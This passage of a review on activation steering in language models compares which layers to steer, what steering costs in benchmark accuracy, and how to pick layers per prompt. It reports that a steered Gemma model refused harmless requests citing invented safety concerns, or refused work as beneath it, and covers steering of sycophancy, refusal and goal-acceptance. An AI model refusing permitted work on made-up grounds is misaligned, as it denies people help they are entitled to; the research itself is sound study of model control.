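Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each story from 1 to 5 on seven measures, including register (how literary the language is), estrangement and coherence, and did this five times for each measure. GPT-4o rescored everything and ranked the stories similarly, with correlations from 0.68 for coherence to 0.94 for register.

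| Steering | Estrangement | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, strength 2–6 | 1.2–1.6 | About 4.0–4.6 |
| Layer 13, strength 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Layer 13, strength 8 | 3.5 | About 2.7 |
| Layer 13 at strength 6, with layer 14 at 3–4.5 | Mostly 2.0–3.3 | Mostly above 2.7 |

Moderate steering at layer 13 raised register from about 1.8 to 3.3 but barely made the stories stranger. Stronger steering did make them strange, but coherence collapsed between strengths of 7.5 and 8. At layer 14, the impossible-event vectors had little effect on their own at lower strengths. At higher strengths, they produced isolated odd phrases and then repetition.

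Vechtomova and colleagues conclude that using both layers produces a combination of estrangement and coherence that one layer can't. Their averages don't show how large this advantage is. If the two vectors are perpendicular, strengths of 6 and 4.5 combine to a strength of √(6² + 4.5²) = 7.5. A strength of 7.5 at layer 13 alone scored 2.5 for estrangement and 3.8 for coherence, both within the ranges for two layers.

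Human readers' ratings support the claim somewhat better. Six people rated 16 stories without knowing how the researchers had made them. The two-layer stories scored 3.75 out of 5 for strangeness, compared with 2.04 for stories made with moderate steering at layer 13, and coherence was at least 4.25 in every condition. The same overall pattern appeared in Mistral 7B, with steering at layers 14 and 17.

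A single strangeness score can't distinguish odd events from an odd style, so the changes in the stories are more informative than the scores. In a two-layer story about someone waiting for transport, the bus is late, then early, then "now". The sentences are grammatical, but the events contradict each other. The researchers also prompted the model to write fragmented, experimental prose. Readers found those stories nearly as strange (3.46), but they commented on the lower-case letters, line breaks and rambling, whereas for the two-layer stories they pointed to odd events.

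Layers 13 and 14 are adjacent, at 41% and 44% depth, so if the experiment does separate manner from events, the vectors are responsible and the difference in depth is unlikely to matter much. Vechtomova and colleagues chose both layers by how well the differences between paired passages agreed, and did not generate stories at every depth. The outputs are also fiction, with no right answer, so they can't show whether a factual reply would keep its claims when steered in the same way.

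### Choosing a task and taking a stance

Steering can also change which tasks a model will do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it carried out. From many choices, they estimated a value for each task, then trained a probe to predict that value from the model's state. The probe's direction is their preference vector.

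Adding the vector at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other steered the choice between them. At layer 23, the first task's chance of being chosen rose from about 1% to about 99% as the vector's strength went from −6% to +6% of the average length of a state. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Emotion vectors had also shifted preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though over a range of layers.

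Gilg and colleagues also repeated the test at 20 layers between 3% and 95% depth. They always used a push of 5% of the average state length, which avoids the problem of fixed-length vectors. In this 62-layer model, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 (27% to 42% depth), peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35.

The window still doesn't completely isolate the effect of depth, because each layer had its own vector from its own probe, and some may have been better than others. But the probes predicted preferences across topics best at layer 32, well past the layer where steering had the most effect, so poor probes are unlikely to explain the weak steering in those later layers.

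In open-ended replies, the same direction had a less consistent effect. With a push of −5%, the model refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. It cooperated without a push, but at +5% it refused some work as beneath it. When asked to rate its own willingness from 1 to 10, it gave answers that went from 0 to 12.

Checking whether the reply did the task would give the same result at both ends, even though the model presents the request as dangerous at one end and unworthy at the other. In the choice experiment, the two ends gave opposite results. The difference probably has to do with the format. When the model chooses between two tasks, raising the value of one makes the model do it. In an open-ended conversation, nothing limits how the model acts on the change, and a strong push in either direction can lead to no answer.

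These examples come closer to framing than anything else in the study, but they are individual replies with no score for framing. Steering with the preference vector might also change factual answers by affecting which claims the model accepts. Without any steering, the vector separated true statements from false ones, with a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations between the group averages. Recording which task the model chose can't rule out an effect on factual answers. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better, but steering had no comparable effect on choices.

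### How much capability does a behavioural gain cost?

Researchers who can't check every claim can at least limit how much steering may damage the model's performance on questions with known answers. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the model chose between two answers, and Raj measured the behavioural gain as the change in the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

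Raj first picked the layer with the largest behavioural effect. At that layer, he measured how each steering strength changed accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag. For each test he took a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, and used the worst of the three. An invented case shows the next step:

| Strength | Behavioural gain | Worst estimated loss |
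|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 9 points | 2.4 points |
| 1.5 | 13 points | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 15 points | 9.0 points |

The best allowed strength is 0.5 with a loss budget of 1 point, 1 with a budget of 3 points, and 1.5 with a budget of 5 points. The best gain available under each budget forms what Raj calls a behaviour–capability frontier. If every push exceeds the budget, the model stays unsteered.

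He then fixed each choice and tested it on new questions. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction (more or less of the behaviour).

| Loss budget | Combinations with a usable push | Pushes that passed both new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a push had to keep a clear behavioural gain and stay within its loss budget on all three capability tests. The behavioural gains mostly persisted on new questions, averaging 12.4 points, so most failures at the strictest budget of 1 point came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty more than real damage, because 1 point is a narrow margin for tests with 1,172 to 1,500 questions.

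Other abilities declined even when a push stayed within its budget. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, although the test used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The drop on worked math problems fits the pattern from layer deletion.

Accuracy can remain stable even when individual answers change. Suppose steering changes 60 of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but at least 120 answers are different. Raj compared steered and unsteered results question by question to calculate his confidence intervals, so he could count the changed answers from those records, but he reports only the net change.

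He also had the models write free-form replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour it showed. No one checked these scores against human ratings.

| Behaviour | Pushed down | No push | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | About 2.08 | 1.86 | About 2.08 |

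Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Pushing against hallucination made free replies slightly more hallucinatory on average. The same vectors generally worked on two-choice questions, shifting answers as intended in 7 of 8 combinations of model and direction on 150 TruthfulQA questions that Raj hadn't used to build or choose the vectors. Steering the middle of a model can therefore change the preferred answer to a two-choice factual question, but it may not have the same effect on written replies. In Llama 3.1, a few steered replies never ended, and Raj left those comparisons out of the scores.

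### Depth, framing and answers in one test

A fair comparison of early, middle and late layers would need the same relative strength at each depth, a score for framing and a check on the answer. None of these five studies combined all three.

| Study | Closest measure of framing | Check on the answer | Comparison of depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | None; rules for format, tense and wording | Filter for broken text | Main steering results from layer 12 |
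| Kang and colleagues | None; length of reply | Relevance and coherence, without truth | Four layers, equal vector length |
| Vechtomova and colleagues | Register and estrangement in fiction | No factual answer to check | Stories from two neighbouring layers |
| Gilg and colleagues | Stance in selected replies | Which task the model chose | 20 layers, equal relative strength |
| Raj | Sycophancy, which may alter framing or the answer | Accuracy on multiple-choice tests | Every layer for behaviour, without equal relative strength |

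In a separate experiment, Raj used the same relative strength at seven depths from 25% to 75%, pushing the model's state by 20% of its typical length. He steered one behaviour and measured how much another changed. These side effects averaged 3.6 points at about 42% depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. One of the behaviours was hallucination, so some measurements involved a choice between a factual answer and an invented one, but the averages by depth combine all the behaviours.

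The side effects were therefore largest at a depth close to the layers where Raj's selection method had placed most of the pushes in the three 32-layer models. If the same is true of framing, pushing at the depth where framing changes most easily may also be likely to change something else, possibly the answer.

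## Does a layer that works for one prompt or model work for another?

Researchers usually choose a steering layer by its average result over many prompts, then use it for every prompt. That layer may not work for another model. For example, persona heads sit at different depths in Qwen and Llama, and DoLa's comparison of layers helped LLaMA-7B but hardly any newer model. Even within one model, the layer with the best average may be a poor choice for many prompts.

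### A toy model with two best layers

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, built a tiny model to prove that the best layer can depend on the input. Its state is a pair of numbers, (a, b), and the model replaces any negative number with zero between layers 1 and 2. A formula then rates how well the layer-2 state produces the desired behaviour. It simplifies to

score = 2a − 0.75 × min(b, 4) + 0.75 × max(b − 12, 0) − 1

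Increasing *a* always helps, but increasing *b* hurts up to 4, makes no difference between 4 and 12, and helps above 12. The difference-in-means vectors are (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

One input has the layer-1 state (1, −32). A push at layer 1 changes this to (2, −38), which becomes (2, 0) at layer 2 and scores 3. Without that push, the layer-2 state is (1, 0), and a push there changes it to (2, 4), which scores 0. For another input, which starts at (1, 16), the layer-1 push lowers b, the second coordinate, to 10 and the score to 0, while the layer-2 push raises b to 20 and the score to 6.

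| Layer-1 state | No push | Push at layer 1 | Push at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Layer 2 has the better average, but for half the inputs, pushing there is worse than doing nothing. Choosing the better layer for each input would raise the average from 2 to 3.5. The researchers picked these numbers to get this result, so the toy model proves only that such cases can exist.

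### How much does a choice per prompt gain?

To test whether this happens in real models, Gadgil and colleagues used 13 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal. They steered each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the log-odds of the target answer. The line's slope is the question's steerability. At a steerability of 1.5, raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

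Using the best layer for each question, instead of one fixed layer per behaviour, raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama (12% of its 32 layers) and 6.5 layers away in Qwen (16% of its 40 layers).

These gains rely on hindsight, because the researchers identified each best layer by steering at every layer and comparing the results. In normal use, the choice has to come first. They therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from a numerical summary of the prompt, and tested it on new questions:

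| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |

The predictor therefore achieves much less than the best choice in hindsight, but it increased the share of questions that moved in the intended direction from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. In the newer Qwen3-32B, steerability rose from 0.229 to 0.985, although a fixed layer had barely worked there.

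A question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, so the predictor doesn't have to find the single best one. Results dropped at the fourth-best layer.

### Several layers per prompt

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (August 2026), Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this idea to several layers at once. They tested six persona traits with yes-or-no questions in Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers.

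The paper's simplest good method for selecting layers steers each layer alone, measures how much this raises the probability of the answer that matches the trait, and picks the layers with the largest gains. When selecting three layers, it did nearly as well as an exhaustive search of all 4,960 possible sets. But the method can only be used when the matching answer is known. If steering layer 12 raises the probability of "Yes" from 40% to 70%, that is a gain of 30 points when "Yes" matches the trait and a loss of 30 points when "No" does.

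For normal use, they replaced the exhaustive search with a system that doesn't need the trait-matching answer as input. A small network ranks the layers from a summary of the prompt, and a classifier predicts which answer matches the trait. The system adds layers in ranked order and stops when another layer no longer helps the predicted answer. On questions where the unsteered model left room for improvement, using the ranker alone to choose three layers achieved 93% of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama and 65% in Aya.

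The table gives Llama's average probability of choosing the right answer as more layers are steered, for one trait, the desire to create allies. Without steering, the average was 81.2%.

| Layers steered | Same layers for every prompt | Per prompt, using the answer | Per prompt, without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 98.1% | 97.1% |

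The first column uses the layers with the best average effect on these same questions, but steering three of them was slightly worse than not steering.

A steered model can also give the right answer with an explanation that isn't fluent. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a severe fluency failure whenever steering raised the perplexity of the model's written explanation by more than 100. Of the 942 failures across all their tests, 915 involved this trait in Llama with every push at full strength. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five.

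Much of this probably comes from the total size of the push. The effective layers lie close together, and their vectors in Llama have an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Five vectors of length 1 with that similarity have a sum of length √(5 + 20 × 0.65), or about 4.2. When the researchers divided each push by the square root of the number of layers, the same trait produced at most 17 failures. The stopping rule also helped, using 2.6 layers on average in Llama and 1.8 in Aya.

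### Best layers for three tasks in three models

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared the best layers for several tasks, including positive sentiment, honest disagreement instead of sycophancy, and respectful replies to toxic prompts. They split each difference-in-means vector into a "sharp" part, where small changes cause large and erratic shifts in the model's behaviour, and a "flat" part, where the behaviour stays stable. The best layers below are for the flat part.

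| Task | Model | Layers tested | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Qwen2.5-7B | 7, 14, 21 | 21 | 75% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 8, 16, 24 | 16 | 50% |
| Sentiment | Mistral-7B | 8, 15, 21 | 15 | 47% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 44% |
| Sycophancy | Mistral-7B | 19, 20, 21 | 19 | 59% |
| Toxicity | Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 16, 22 | 10 | 36% |
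| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 12, 20 | 20 | 63% |
| Toxicity | Mistral-7B | 8, 15, 21 | 21 | 66% |

Azizi and colleagues describe sycophancy as a task for middle layers, but their test could hardly have given another result. They tested no layer deeper than 57% of the way through Qwen or 50% of the way through Llama, and in Mistral they tested only layers between 59% and 66%. In five of the nine table rows, the best layer is the shallowest or deepest one tested, so an untested layer beyond it might have done better.

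They also give a failure rate for each best layer, supposedly the share of inputs that steering pushed the wrong way. There are twelve rates, including those for a fourth task, and ten of them equal the layer's relative depth to the nearest per cent. This is probably a labelling error, so the rates are unreliable.

The best layer can also depend on how researchers build the vector. At layer 19 of Mistral, the flat part of the sycophancy vector made the target first word 31.7 points more probable than an opposing one. The full difference-in-means vector at the same layer made the target word 2.8 points less probable than the opposing one.

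### Choosing a layer without trying them all

Steering at every layer takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for clues in the examples they already use to build the vector. Each pair of examples gives a difference between two states, and the difference-in-means vector is the average of these differences. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, discuss three ways to score a layer from them:

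- Separability is high when the two groups of states lie far apart compared with the variation inside each group.
- Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. If it is high, one push should suit most examples.
- Spread, their own measure, treats each difference as a point and takes the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points.

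An invented example, with one number per state, shows how the scores can conflict. At layer A, one pair goes from −1 to 1 and another from −3 to 3, so the differences are 2 and 6. At layer B, the pairs go from −1.5 to 1.5 and from −2.5 to 2.5, so the differences are 3 and 5. The steering vector is 4 at both layers.

| Score | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 | 4 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.94 |
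| Agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Separability favours layer B and spread favours layer A. Agreement can't tell them apart because it ignores the lengths of the differences. (The real method first rescales every coordinate, which doesn't change the order here.)

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rules on six persona traits. The table shows the average probability of the right answer after steering only the layer each rule ranks highest. LayerNavigator, an earlier rule, adds separability and agreement together.

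| Rule | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.7% | 77.6% | 64.3% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| Random layer | 70.5% | 80.0% | 63.9% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| Separability | 72.8% | 79.7% | 61.1% | 85.9% | 82.8% |
| LayerNavigator | 73.8% | 81.3% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
| Spread | 72.8% | 83.4% | 64.9% | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| Spread, directions only | 72.8% | 82.7% | 71.8% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

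In the full comparison, which also steered two or three layers at once, spread beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 cases, tied in 1 and lost in 7. The directions-only version, which first scales every difference to the same length, won 10, tied 1 and lost 4. Its largest gains were all on Qwen-3B.

The theory behind spread doesn't explain these results well. Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier rules leave out the lengths of the differences, but their own more successful version leaves them out too. That version tends to rank layers higher when the differences point in many directions, which is nearly the opposite of how agreement ranks them. They prove that spread and separability can rank layers in opposite orders, but not that a wide spread makes the average vector more effective.

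Testing the layers still gives better results. On the same five models, Nelwan and Wicaksono's ranker, which learns from actual steering runs, averaged 81.3%, while the spread method averaged 78.9%. Covering all six traits took the ranker an average of 15.9 minutes per model and the spread method 8.4.

### Easy to detect, hard to change

Separability measures how easily a property can be detected at a layer, but it was a poor guide to which layers to steer. When one, two or three layers were steered, random choices beat the most separable layers in 10 of 15 cases. In Qwen-3B, steering the most separable layer gave worse results than not steering at all.

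One explanation is that detecting a property depends only on the states at that layer, whereas changing it also depends on how later layers respond. Suppose honest and dishonest states are 2 units apart at layer 10 and 4 units apart at layer 20, with the same variation within each group, so they are easier to tell apart at layer 20. If moving a state one unit toward the honest group raises the honest answer's score by 0.5 at layer 10 but only 0.1 at layer 20, moving it the full distance between the groups raises the score by 1 at layer 10 and 0.4 at layer 20. The response might be weaker at layer 20 because attention heads have already copied the information elsewhere, so later layers no longer use it from this position.

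The layers where a trait is easiest to detect can be either earlier or later than the layers where steering works better. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, separability and LayerNavigator both selected layers 21 to 23, while the directions-only spread rule selected layers 33 to 35, near the end of the 36-layer model. The right answer's average probability was 51.6% with LayerNavigator's layers and 84.9% with the later ones. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked best well before the layer where probes predicted preferences best.

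*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared steering directions in four diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In DREAM, a masked diffusion model, steering one property at a time with a probe's direction produced text that a classifier assigned to the target with 90.0% confidence, at a perplexity of 13.2. The difference-in-means direction did better, with 95.5% confidence and a perplexity of 12.2. In MDLM, the probe's direction gave more control (80.2% against 69.9%) but much higher perplexity (463 against 309). The experiment compares directions, not layers, so it supports only the general point that a direction that detects a property well may make the text worse when used for steering.

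### What the best layer of a sweep leaves out

Many claims that a trait belongs to a particular layer rest on the highest score in a sweep. Suppose a researcher steers for warmth and honesty at six layers and gets these invented scores, each uncertain by about 4 points:

| Trait | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 58 | 64 | 62 | 63 | 61 | 57 |
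| Honesty | 57 | 62 | 63 | 61 | 65 | 59 |

In the full results, steering either warmth or honesty works about equally well at any layer from 12 to 18. The best layer is 12 for warmth and 18 for honesty, but a new set of prompts could easily reverse that order. Reporting only the best layers would make it seem that the model handles the two traits in different places.

The highest measured score also tends to overstate that layer's true score. If 32 layers all had a true score of 60 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest measured score would be about 66 on average. Neighbouring layers usually share some of their errors, which reduces this effect, but the highest-scoring layer still needs a test on new prompts.

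A fair comparison would report

- the score at every layer and without steering, with its uncertainty;
- the range of layers whose scores are too close to the best one to tell apart;
- the result on new prompts at a layer chosen beforehand;
- each trait's score at the other trait's best layer.

The last item tests specialisation most directly. If the results for honesty are almost as good at layer 12 as at layer 18, there is little reason to call layer 18 the honesty layer.

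Nelwan and Wicaksono tried a similar exchange between prompts. In all 12 combinations of trait and model, a prompt's own best layers worked better than the best layers of another prompt with the same right answer. But they had chosen each prompt's layers for their effect on that prompt, which gave those layers an advantage in this comparison.

Their one-layer results allow a fairer comparison, because the ranker chooses a layer without access to the answer. They compared the ranker with the fixed layer that had the best average effect on the test questions. In Llama, the ranker raised the right answer's probability by 0.5 to 2.9 points more than the fixed layer did. In Aya, the two were within a point of each other for every trait. So in these two models, when only one layer is steered, a well-chosen fixed layer works nearly as well as choosing a layer for each prompt. Choosing per prompt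 matters much more when several layers are steered at once.
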